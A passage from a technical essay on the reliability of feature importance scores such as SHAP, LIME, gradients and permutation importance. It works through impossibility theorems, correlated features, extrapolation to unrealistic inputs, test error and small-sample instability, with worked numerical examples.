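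SHAP scores measure how far each fact moves the expected number of activities away from 17/12. The zero is correct by that measure, but it is a very poor explanation of why the tree predicted exactly 1. Marques-Silva and Huang blame two aspects of SHAP: it considers every subset of known facts, and it treats the predicted classes as numbers. Changing only the second is enough to fix the problem in this tree. If $v(S)$ is the probability that the prediction equals 1, honours status gets a score of 1/2 and the other two features get 0.

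*The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper from the same line of work, also attributes the problem to the choice of $v(S)$ rather than the Shapley rule, and proposes a replacement for $v(S)$. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs misleading scores for regression models, whose outputs are real quantities, so the problem is not limited to classes with arbitrary numbers.

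Marques-Silva and Huang examined how common such cases are by checking every non-constant function of four yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no output. In over 99 percent of these functions, an irrelevant feature could have a non-zero score, and in over 55 percent it could outrank a relevant one. An irrelevant feature could rank first in only 1.9 percent, and no function showed a complete reversal like the one in the college's tree. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any even number of features, starting at four, some function gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a non-zero score.

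None of this shows how often serious reversals occur in trained models. Most of the listed functions look nothing like a model anyone would fit, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) concedes that checking every function is possible only with a few features. The milder faults are common, but they count as faults only if one accepts the logical standard. For example, a student's field does carry information about the output until one knows whether she is an honours student.

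### Scores that do no better than guessing

A refused loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether importance scores can be used to answer such questions. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own curve.

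Suppose the applicant uses some rule to decide from the score whether the output rises or falls. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models with a particular rising pattern near his income, and let $p_{\text{fall}}$ be the same for a falling pattern. If the model family is rich enough, then

$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the score has a better guarantee than a coin toss. The family is rich enough if it can combine the local pattern with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

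The proof uses the average prediction, which depends on how the model treats people very different from the applicant. Changing the model only for those people can give the feature any score while leaving predictions near the applicant the same. Any score can therefore occur whether the prediction near the applicant rises or falls as the feature increases.

The same thing can happen with a function as simple as $f(x) = x^2 - x$. Suppose the input has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The average output is then 0.6 and the output at $x = 1$ is 0, so any complete method gives a score of −0.6 there. But the slope at $x = 1$ is +1, so a small increase in the input raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of functions like this one, with a randomly chosen coefficient, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

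The main theorem concerns guarantees across all models in a family, so it doesn't rule out useful scores for the models people train. To test those models, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the model's response. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

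These results make it hard to dismiss the theorem as applying only to contrived models, but they concern small changes near one input, whereas SHAP compares the input with an average. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly, and they do not conclude that people should abandon complicated models. They calculate, for example, that about 20,000 evaluations of a smooth model would detect an effect from ten pixels containing a watermark over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. An auditor with access to the model could run this test without SHAP or a simpler model.

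### When an explanation narrows anything down

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from what the recipient of an explanation already knows. He knows that the model belongs to some family, and he knows its prediction for his own case. Let $F_{\text{predict}}$ be all the functions in the family that give this prediction, and let $F_{\text{explain}}$ be those that also give the same explanation. Now draw a random sample $S$ of other cases, and write $F|_S$ for all the combinations of predictions that functions in $F$ can produce on it. The explanation is informative if

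$$\Pr_S\bigl(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out at least one combination of predictions that was possible before it was given. Many explanations fail to meet even this very weak requirement.

Gradients are informative for linear functions, because the slope and one prediction determine the whole function. They are uninformative if the model family also includes functions with tiny wiggles, since a wiggle can produce any slope at one point while leaving predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. SHAP with marginal averaging is informative for decision trees with a known depth limit, but not for trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores for a case depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can fit the sampled cases using tiny branches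 that exclude those inputs.

More surprisingly, SHAP is also uninformative for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth. In an additive model, each SHAP score is the height of a feature's curve at that input, relative to the curve's average. If the curve can jump anywhere, its height at one point doesn't limit its height at nearby points. Explaining any finite number of inputs doesn't solve this problem.

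Günther and colleagues think uninformative explanations can still serve as rough guides in debugging or exploring data. They judge an explanation by what its recipient can rule out with certainty, and leave merely probable conclusions to future work. A depth limit can also matter less in practice than in theory, because the proof for depth-limited trees uses a sample larger than the maximum number of leaves, which is over a million for trees of depth 20.

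They advise accompanying an explanation with facts about the model, such as its depth or how fast its output can change. This gives Rudin's view some unexpected support. If someone can rely on an explanation only when they know that the model is simple, it is reasonable to ask whether they could read the model instead. But a model can be simple enough for its explanations to be informative and still be too large to read.

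### Faults that perfect learning would not cure

All these critiques take the model as given. SHAP would still split the product equally between its two features if training had produced the best possible predictor $f^*$, and honours status would still score zero if the college's tree described its students exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues also treat the model as already learned, so their theorem would still apply with more data.

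The impossibility result of Caraker and colleagues is different because it requires several good models that rank features differently, which could not happen with a single, perfectly learned model. The errors in the scores of $2.5a + 1.2b$ also come from imperfect learning.

A readable model needs no post-hoc score, so it avoids the first kind of fault but not the second. Anyone can read the weights 2.5 and 1.2 from the faulty formula without SHAP, but the true weights are 3 and 1.

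### Where readable models fall short

Rudin's argument from noise does not extend to images and text. She accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate both fields, and attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. For images, she proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She says such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. A user can follow only the final sum, because a deep network still calculates the similarities.

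The more serious difficulty with tabular data is that analysts fit readable models to limited data too. Rudin acknowledges that a small change in the data can produce a completely different decision tree, and that linear models have the same problem when features are strongly correlated. She considers this an advantage, because experts can choose from equally accurate trees the one they find easiest to interpret.

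That may be a sensible way to choose a model for a court or a hospital, but it is a poor way to discover which features matter in the world. If a biologist picks a tree because it contains the genes she expected, finding them there is not evidence for her theory. A simple model can also leave out features that matter. When the noise had variance 10, the formula $3a$ was good enough to use, but someone who read it as a description of the world would conclude that $b$ had no effect.

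To learn about the data-generating process, Rudin prefers the Rashomon importance distribution or matching methods over inspecting any single model, even a readable one. Matching methods compare nearly identical cases that differ in one variable.

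## Whether a low test error vouches for the scores

Matching methods don't use a fitted model, but most analysts who want to learn about the world still compute scores from one. They usually trust the scores because the model predicts well. Statisticians who treat scores as estimates need models close to the best possible predictor $f^*$, the models in a Rashomon set are chosen by their loss, and Rudin recommends a readable model when it is as accurate as a black box. Only someone who wants just to describe the model can ignore the test error.

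Molnar and colleagues write that an interpretation can only be as good as its underlying model. To illustrate this, they fitted three models to data whose outcome was $X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus noise, and drew partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. A linear model could not fit the curved relationship and had high error on both training and test data. A random forest had low training error but much higher test error, and its plots were jagged. A support vector machine, which here fits a smooth function, had low error on both and came closest to the true curves.

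In another of their examples, boosted trees overfitted 20 features of pure noise, and SHAP gave weight to features simply because the trees used them. The best prediction would have been a constant, so an analyst who compared the trees' test error with that of a constant would have seen that the trees had learned nothing worth interpreting.

A high test error is a good reason not to read feature importance scores as facts about the world. Whether a low test error is a reason to believe them depends on which errors it rules out, and the model can still have errors that some scores magnify.

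### How noise hides a model's errors

Under squared loss, a model's excess risk is its squared distance from $f^*$, and the test error estimates this plus the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with variance 1, the model has an excess risk of 0.01, and the analyst has 1,000 test cases. A squared noise term has variance 2, so the standard error of her test error is about $\sqrt{2/1000} \approx 0.045$. Even the test error of $f^*$ would typically fall between 0.96 and 1.04, so she can't tell from a result of 1.01 whether the model has an excess risk of 0.01 or none.

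With 80,000 test cases the standard error falls to 0.005, but a test error of 1.01 could still come from either a faulty model with noise of variance 1 or a perfect model with noise of variance 1.01. Molnar and colleagues note that nobody knows the lowest achievable error in most practical situations. An analyst who can measure the outcome several times at identical inputs can estimate the noise directly, but few datasets allow this.

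An excess risk of 0.01 is small next to noise of 1, but it puts the model 0.1 away from $f^*$ in root mean square, because this distance is the square root of the excess risk. Two models with this excess risk can err in opposite directions and lie 0.2 apart. For example, let $f^*$ be $a + 0.1b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The model $a$, which ignores $b$, and the model $a + 0.2b$, which gives $b$ twice its correct weight, both have an excess risk of 0.01. At $b = 2$ the correct SHAP score for $b$ is 0.2, but the two models give 0 and 0.4. The correct permutation importance of $b$ is 0.02, but the models give 0 and 0.04. Because the models have the same risk, no test set, however large, gives a reason to prefer either.

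The excess risk does limit how wrong some scores can be. For SHAP with conditional averaging, a little algebra gives

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(f^*))^2\bigr]} \;\le\; \sqrt{R(f) - R(f^*)}$$

This is because SHAP averages the model's output over the unknown features, and averaging an error cannot increase its typical size. With an excess risk of 0.01, SHAP scores are off by at most 0.1 in root mean square over the population. That is at most 10 percent for a strong feature whose scores are typically around 1. The correct scores of $b$ are typically only 0.1, so an error of the same size can make them vanish or double, as happens in the example, and the excess risk must be much lower to ensure that scores this small are accurate.

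The noise problem also shrinks when outcomes are nearly noiseless, because a model's excess risk cannot exceed its total risk. If the total risk is 0.0001, the model's predictions are within 0.01 of the best possible in root mean square, whatever the noise variance. Even so, its importance scores may be wrong.

### Accurate outputs with the wrong slopes

Suppose that the truth is simply $a$, that $a$ and $b$ are independent, and that the fitted model is

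$$f(a, b) = a + 0.01\sin(1000b)$$

The model's error never exceeds 0.01 at any input. Its excess risk is about 0.00005, since the square of a sine wave averages one half. But its slope in the irrelevant feature $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = 10\cos(1000b)$$

which reaches 10, while its slope in $a$ is always 1. At about 94 percent of inputs, gradient attribution ranks $b$ above $a$.

Permutation importance gives the correct scores here, 0 for $b$ and 2 for $a$. Shuffling $b$ replaces one tiny wiggle with another of the same typical size, and neither is related to the outcome, so the expected error stays the same. SHAP gives $b$ a score of at most about 0.01. Integrated gradients gives it at most 0.02, because the ups and downs along the path cancel. All of these scores depend on differences between outputs, which are close to the true differences because the model's error is small.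 But a derivative divides a difference in output by a tiny difference in input, so a small error in the output can become a large error in the slope.

SmoothGrad removes the wiggle only if it averages the gradient over enough noisy copies of the input. The slope in $b$ has a typical size of about 7. With 50 copies spread over several wiggles, the average is off by about $7/\sqrt{50} \approx 1$, which is as large as the slope of the feature that matters. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 copies.

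The example is extreme, and what makes it extreme is how sharply the model bends. Let $e$ be the model's error as a function of one feature. If $e$ never exceeds $E$ in size, and its second derivative never exceeds $M$, a classical inequality limits the error in the slope:

$$|e'| \le \sqrt{2EM}$$

In the example, $E$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 10,000, so the limit is about 14, which allows the slope of 10. If the second derivative could not exceed 2, the slope would be wrong by at most 0.2. A small enough error and a limit on curvature together show that the gradient is close to correct. The test error doesn't measure curvature, so the analyst has to get that limit from the model itself. Günther and colleagues similarly advise accompanying an explanation with facts such as how fast the model's output can change.

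### Inputs that never occur in the data

Permutation importance has its own weakness, which appears when features depend on each other. Let $a$ and $b$ be identical in every case, with variance 1, and let the truth again be $a$. The model $6a - 5b$ equals $a$ on every real case, so it has no excess risk at all. Shuffling $a$ turns the prediction into $6\tilde a - 5b$, which differs from the truth by $6(\tilde a - a)$. The variance of $\tilde a - a$ is 2, so

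$$\text{PI}_a = 36 \times 2 = 72, \qquad \text{PI}_b = 25 \times 2 = 50$$

A model that had learned the formula $a$ would give scores of 2 and 0. SHAP with marginal averaging is just as far off. At $a = b = 1$, it gives 6 and −5 instead of 1 and 0.

As with the twin thermometers, the errors come from shuffled cases in which the features differ, and no real test set contains such cases. Real features are rarely exact copies, as they are in both examples, but the scores can vary nearly as much at a small excess risk when the features are close copies. If $a$ and $b$ have correlation $\rho$, the model $(1+k)a - kb$ has an excess risk of $2k^2(1-\rho)$. The table shows the results when $k$ is as far from zero, in either direction, as an excess risk of 0.01 allows.

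| Correlation | Size of $k$ | Importance of $a$ when $k$ is positive | Importance of $a$ when $k$ is negative | Importance of $b$ in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 2.14 | 1.86 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 2.94 | 1.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 5.80 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

The correct values are 2 and 0 in every row. At a correlation of 0.99, the model $0.29a + 0.71b$ makes the irrelevant feature look more than five times as important as the relevant one. But its excess risk is only 0.01, which is too small to detect with a test set of 1,000 cases when the noise has variance 1.

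### How trees and networks fill the gaps

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, examined what common models do with such unrealistic inputs. In their test case, the outcome is a known linear function of ten features between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features each have a coefficient of 1, so they should be equally important. The sixth has a coefficient of 0, and the last four have coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Hooker and colleagues made $X_1$ and $X_2$ increasingly correlated and changed nothing else. As the correlation rose, permutation importance tended to rank these two features higher.

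To find out why, they took a simpler case in which the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise and $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ but irrelevant. The data lie along a diagonal band, and shuffling moves cases into the empty corners. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same box as the new case. In a corner where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, the nearest box may contain cases that match on $x_1$ or cases that match on $x_2$, depending on where the tree split. A forest averages over both kinds of tree, so its prediction in the corner depends on $x_2$ as well as $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ therefore changes the predictions and gives the irrelevant feature a positive score.

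A forest has a fairly consistent bias in the corners, but a neural network's predictions there depend more on chance in a single training run. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 small networks on such data and found that their predictions varied far more away from the data than near it. This variation inflates the scores because any large change in the prediction tends to raise the error.

### Drawing realistic values or training again

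Hooker and colleagues conclude that there is "no free variable importance". An analyst with dependent features has to build at least one more model, and they compare four ways of doing this:

1. Keep the fitted model and redraw the feature realistically, as conditional feature importance does.
2. Delete the feature and train again, as LOCO does.
3. Shuffle the feature, train a new model on the shuffled data, and compare its error with the original's.
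4. Redraw the feature as in the first method, and then train a new model as in the third.

Each method avoids making the model predict on inputs unlike its training data. In the third, for example, the new model is trained with the shuffled column, so it can learn to ignore it. Shuffling a column instead of deleting it also keeps the number of features the same, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically. In the simulation, the four methods ranked the features in much the same order for forests, networks and linear models alike.

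The methods all reduce the scores of correlated features. For a linear model, Hooker and colleagues prove that every one of them is proportional, at least approximately, to

$$\beta_j^2 \times \text{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient, and the second factor is the variance that remains in the feature once the others are known. A feature that the others almost determine gets a score near zero, even if its coefficient is large. Dividing by the second factor corrects this, but the correction is exact only for linear models. As a more reliable check, Hooker and colleagues suggest removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then retraining the model.

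The difference also appears in real data. In one example, a random forest predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked among the important features by the forest's default permutation scores, but was quite unimportant when it was shuffled and the forest retrained. An analyst who kept only the features with the highest default scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year. Season and month carry much of the same information as temperature, so some of this gap arises because the two scores measure different things, not because of an error.

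These remedies have drawbacks. Retraining multiplies the computing time by roughly the number of features, which is tolerable for a forest with 14 features but not for a large network with thousands of genes. It also adds the excess risk of a second model, which can give a useful feature a negative LOCO score. Conditional sampling needs only one outcome model, but it requires the distribution of each feature given all the others. Hooker and colleagues could calculate that distribution exactly because they had simulated the data, and they note that this will rarely be possible.

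*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for conditional sampling. The method first converts each feature to a standard normal scale by matching ranks. It then predicts the feature from the others on that scale, shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and converts the result to the original scale. The final conversion keeps each value within the range that the feature really takes. The paper proves that the new cases follow the distribution of the real ones if the dependence among the features is a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features are jointly normal after each one has been rescaled. A feature that can take only certain values in combination with others would break this assumption.

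### An accurate model with absurd scores

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with 2,000 cases and a correlation of 0.9 between the first two features. On new data, the linear model and the neural network explained about 99 percent of the variation, and the random forest explained 85 percent. Ordinary shuffling inflated the scores of the correlated features only for the forest. For the two more accurate models, it gave nearly the same scores as when the features were independent.

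This result supports using accuracy as a guide, but it compares different kinds of model. The linear model had the right form, so its predictions were correct even in the empty corners, and the network evidently came close. The forest was both less accurate and more prone to errors where there was no data, so we cannot tell which explains its scores.

Their second experiment, on the Boston housing data, suggests the opposite. The data record home values in 506 neighbourhoods along with 13 features, such as the property tax rate, the crime rate and access to highways. The most accurate of the three models, a linear regression that also included the product of every pair of features, explained 92 percent of the variation in the test data. The network explained 85 percent and the forest 80 percent.

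The regression had by far the least credible scores. Under ordinary shuffling, its most important feature was the share of land zoned for large lots, with a permutation importance of about 220. The variance of the outcome is 84, so shuffling this one feature made the regression far worse than always guessing the mean. When Borgonovo and colleagues replaced the shuffled values with realistic ones, the score fell to 0.72, and the tax rate and highway access became the top features.

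SHAP did no better. For one observation with an actual value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the regression predicted 6.0, but the SHAP score for the tax rate was 448. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, about −16.5 here, so other features must have received large negative scores. The regression predicted −1,000 for one of the altered inputs that SHAP used in this calculation.

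The regression's accuracy and its scores both depend on its products of features. Thirteen features have 78 pairs, and the product of two features can improve predictions on realistic combinations but give wild predictions on combinations that never occur. A forest averages outcomes it has seen, so it never predicts a negative house price, and ordinary shuffling affected its scores much less. Choosing among the three models by test error would have meant picking the one with the worst standard scores.

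The corrected scores are also open to dispute. The land feature still scored 54 with knockoffs, another method of generating realistic values. Both methods assume a Gaussian copula, and both should have avoided unrealistic inputs if that assumption had been right. The gap between 0.72 and 54 suggests that how the replacement values are drawn can matter about as much as whether they are restricted to realistic ones.

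### How researchers read the scores

These problems do harm mainly when people read scores as descriptions of the data rather than of the model, and a review of business research suggests that many do. Of 150 papers that applied SHAP or LIME to a model, the reviewers judged that 42 percent clearly used the scores to draw conclusions about the data, and that another 15 percent used language that could be read that way. The share of clear cases was about the same, 42.5 percent, when the reviewers extended the count to 181 papers. Of the clear cases in the original 150, 76 percent had appeared in top journals. Typical conclusions were that raising a feature with a positive SHAP score would raise the outcome, or that policy makers should focus on the top-ranked features.

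The reviewers then tested such conclusions on simulated loan applications. They generated 5,000 applicants with ten features each and used a formula to decide who got a loan. A neural network classified 86 percent of test cases correctly. For 100 applicants, the reviewers checked whether the scores matched the true effects in the formula on sign, ranking, and top features. On signs and rankings, SHAP did no better than random numbers.

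That comparison is unfair to SHAP by the reviewers' own mathematics. In a linear model, a SHAP score is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, so a correct score for income is negative for everyone who earns less than average, even if income has a positive effect. The signs of the score and the coefficient then agree for only about half the applicants, even if the model is perfect. When the reviewers divided each score by the difference between the feature's value and its average, the mean rank correlation with the true effects rose from nearly 0 to about 0.6 for the same network. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from reading SHAP scores as coefficients, not from a fault in learning.

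With this correction in place, the reviewers compared networks with AUCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random approved applicant above a random rejected one. For both SHAP and LIME, scores from the more accurate networks agreed better with the true effects on all three measures. Even at an AUC of 0.99, the agreement was not close to perfect, and some scores still had the wrong sign.

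One likely reason is that the features depended on each other. In the original data, an applicant's credit score was calculated from other features, including late payments and the share of available credit in use. After the reviewers made the features independent, LIME could identify the top one, two or three features, which it had rarely or never done before. But this also changed what counted as a correct answer, because the true effect of a dependent feature had included effects that passed through other features.

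In later simulations on 81 datasets, the scores' agreement with the truth again depended on the model's accuracy, but a minority of results were much worse than the rest. Two models with nearly equal accuracy ranked the same feature 1st and 11th. Higher accuracy helps on average, but an analyst with one dataset and one model cannot tell whether her scores are among the much worse results.

### When coefficients serve as the correct answer

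A larger experiment led to a more negative conclusion. *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, reports simulations with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The post does not necessarily reflect the Bank's views. In the simulations, the outcome was a linear formula plus noise. In one version of the data the features were independent, and in the other they were mildly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a few stronger correlations.

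Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance to each. Over 500 repetitions, they compared the resulting rankings of the top ten features with the ranking of the coefficients in the formula. The rank correlation was close to 1 when the features were independent, but the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 when they were correlated, and some runs had negative correlations. Features among the true top three often dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, and features with little or no true importance rose into it.

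They conclude that the methods are reliable only when features are independent. The conclusion depends on whether the coefficients are what the scores are supposed to measure, and for the linear regression one can work this out. With 50,000 rows, a linear regression recovers 50 coefficients almost exactly unless the noise is enormous or some features are nearly copies of each other. The permutation importance of a feature in a correctly fitted linear model is

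$$\text{PI}_j = 2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$$

The formula does not depend on correlations between features. If all the features have the same variance, permutation importance ranks them by the size of their coefficients, whether or not they are correlated. The average size of the SHAP scores, computed with marginal averaging, gives the same ranking.

If the rankings from the linear regression also got much worse, unequal variances are the likely cause. A feature with coefficient 2 and variance 1 has a permutation importance of 8, and one with coefficient 1 and variance 9 has an importance of 18. The second feature contributes more to the differences between predictions, so ranking it first is correct, but it would count as an error if the ranking were compared with the coefficients. A common way to simulate correlated features is to mix independent ones, which makes their variances unequal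 unless they are rescaled afterwards. Cickovic and Serafino do not say whether they rescaled their features.

Some of the drop for the forests and boosted trees probably comes from a real failure of learning. Trees can split on a correlated feature instead of the one in the formula, and the forests in the ten-feature test also tended to favour correlated features.

Conditional methods would not make the scores match the coefficients. Cickovic and Serafino mention conditional SHAP as a remedy in principle, though it is hard to compute with many features. But conditional scores differ from the coefficients by design. In the ten-feature test, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional importance of the first two features, which each have a coefficient of 1. It is 0.167 for each when they are independent and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. In the correlated case, the feature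 with a coefficient of 0.5 has a conditional importance of 0.044, so a perfectly accurate conditional method would rank it above the first two, and this would count as an error if the scores were judged against the coefficients.

Two further effects make the drop hard to interpret. With only ten ranks, one misplaced feature can greatly lower the rank correlation. If the top feature falls to tenth place and the other nine each move up by one, the correlation is 0.45. The explanation methods also have errors unrelated to learning. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) measured these by applying Kernel SHAP and LIME to a transparent model whose importances can be calculated exactly. Kernel SHAP put about 86 percent of feature pairs in the right order with 25 samples and about 93 percent with 500. LIME levelled off at about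 81 percent however many samples it used, and its ten strongest features included only about six of the correct ten. In the Bank of England staff's experiment, such errors must have been small when the features were independent, because the agreement was nearly perfect, but they may have grown as the features became more correlated.

Computing the same scores from both the true formula and the fitted models could separate these causes. Any disagreement between the true formula's scores and the coefficients would be due to the scoring method or to the choice of coefficients as the correct answer. Only the additional disagreement found with the fitted models would be due to learning. Conti and colleagues did something similar with LIME and a random forest, measuring LIME's agreement with the forest's own ranking separately from its agreement with the known truth. At low noise levels, LIME agreed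 much more with the forest than with the truth. They interpret this as a sign that the forest relied more on redundant features than on the truly relevant ones. In that case, the main fault was in what the forest had learned rather than in LIME's explanation of it.

Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the fall to between 0.3 and 0.8 comes from bad learning and how much from a mismatched target. The fall is still a fair warning against reading scores as coefficients, since that reading fails whatever the cause. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting importance for groups of related features, such as all those that describe a borrower's credit behaviour. Grouping helps because the combined contribution of $a$ and $b$ is the same in all perfectly fitted models, however they split the weight between the two. For $6a - 5b$, shuffling the pair as a unit gives an importance of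 2, the same as for the formula $a$. Cickovic and Serafino also admit that defining sensible groups can become a research task in itself.

### What perfect prediction would leave open

In the cases so far, the scores misled because the model was slightly inaccurate, or because it was accurate only where there were data. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not justify claims about how a phenomenon works.

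They argue that neither check compares the model's inner workings with those of the phenomenon. A scientist tests whether a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check can therefore distinguish a model that has found the mechanism from one that reaches the same outcomes by another route. Making both checks stricter does not help. A more detailed account of a network's circuits, for instance, still describes the network rather than the phenomenon.

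The model $6a - 5b$, for example, predicts perfectly, and an explanation that gives the weights 6 and −5 is perfectly faithful to it, but the outcome depends on $a$ alone. To discover this, someone would have to run an experiment in the world, changing $a$ without changing $b$ and observing the outcome, rather than test the model better.

Oh and Jin accept that accurate tracking is enough to justify belief in a model's predictions. If a model has forecast rentals well for years, an analyst has good reason to believe tomorrow's forecast without knowing how the model arrives at it. They deny only that the same record supports a claim about mechanism.

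By structure they mean causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, not predictive regularities. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to using LOCO to test whether a feature improves prediction once the others are known. With two perfect models, LOCO answers that question correctly, because the answer depends only on the lowest achievable risks.

A scientist who wants mechanisms can still use the scores, but only as a source of hypotheses. Oh and Jin think even a hypothesis needs some outside support, such as an existing theory, agreement with a system whose workings are known, or a possible experiment. Without that support, the scientist can't tell a feature that matters in the phenomenon from one that happens to help prediction in the training data. They believe scientists already act on this, and that none would publish a claim about mechanism based only on an accurate network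 and a faithful set of scores. The business papers that advised policy makers based on SHAP scores suggest that some fields are less careful.

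## Whether limited data show in the stated uncertainty

Analysts often attach an error bar to each feature importance score, but whether a narrow bar is good evidence of enough data depends on what varied in the calculation. Many popular tools keep the trained model fixed, so their error bars can be narrow even when the model was trained on very few rows.

### Fifty rows and two correlated features

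Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ plus noise of variance 1, and the two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The analyst has 50 rows and fits an ordinary linear regression. The regression has the right form, and its coefficients are correct on average over many samples. She ranks the features by the average size of their SHAP scores, which for this model gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their fitted coefficients.

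Her data determine the sum of the two coefficients well but their difference badly. Only rows in which the features differ help to separate them, and $x_1 - x_2$ has a variance of just 0.1. With $n$ rows, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the gap between the fitted coefficients varies from sample to sample with variance

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2) \approx \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}$$

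The variance of the fitted gap here is $2/(50 \times 0.05) = 0.8$. Its standard deviation is 0.89, which is larger than the true gap of 0.5. The fitted gap is therefore negative in about 29 percent of samples, so the analyst ranks the weaker feature first in those samples. In about 13 percent of samples, $x_2$ gets a negative coefficient.

| Rows | Standard deviation of the fitted gap | Samples with the wrong ranking | Average excess risk |
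|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.89 | 29% | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 4% | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.09 | Fewer than one in ten million | 0.0004 |

Suppose her 50 rows produce the model $0.6x_1 + 0.9x_2$. An error this large is common, since the model is less than one standard deviation from the truth, and it adds only 0.016 to the risk. When both features equal 1, their SHAP scores are 0.6 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 0.5. SHAP has an exact formula for linear models, so repeating the calculation would give the same two scores every time, and an error bar based on the repetitions would have zero width.

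The same can happen with real data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compares SHAP rankings across the members of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. On data from the Framingham heart study, diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one member and ranked last in some others.

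Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data with 30 features and explained them with an exact form of SHAP for trees. The order of importance was unstable for 41 percent of the 435 pairs of features, compared with 92 percent under an approximate version of SAGE. The same pairs tended to be unstable under both methods, with a correlation of 0.47, and they conclude that the instability comes from correlated features rather than the choice of method. But that correlation is only moderate, and the gap between 41 and 92 percent suggests that the method matters too.

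### Chance associations among many features

Limited data cause more problems when there are many features to choose from. In *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) warn that an unrelated feature can happen to correlate with the outcome in the sample. They say this spurious correlation can lead to false scientific conclusions.

Take 50 rows, 1,000 features and an outcome unrelated to any of them. If the analyst picks one feature in advance, its correlation with the outcome in her sample will typically be about $1/\sqrt{50} = 0.14$ in size. The largest of the 1,000 correlations will be much larger. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive its distribution. If the features are independent and $\hat R$ is the largest correlation in absolute size, then $n\hat R^2$ behaves approximately like the largest of 1,000 squared standard normal variables. That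 largest square is typically about 11.5, which gives

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{11.5/50} \approx 0.48$$

If the analyst tested this feature as though it were the only one, she would get a p-value below 0.001. With 5,000 rows, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.05.

Combinations of features can fit noise even better. In an example from the same paper, a Lasso regression was used to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. It selected 25 of them, and the refitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. Fan and his co-authors ask whether this fit is better than chance. Even 25 unrelated features chosen in advance would reach a correlation of about 0.53 across 90 people, and the Lasso could choose its 25 from 47,292.

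A model trained on few rows will often give weight to irrelevant features that correlate with the outcome by chance, and SHAP values accurately reflect that weight. Permutation importance is safer if the analyst computes it on new rows, where an irrelevant feature that is independent of the others scores zero on average. An analyst with 50 rows loses this protection if she uses all of them to choose features before setting some aside for testing, because the chance correlation is then in the test rows too.

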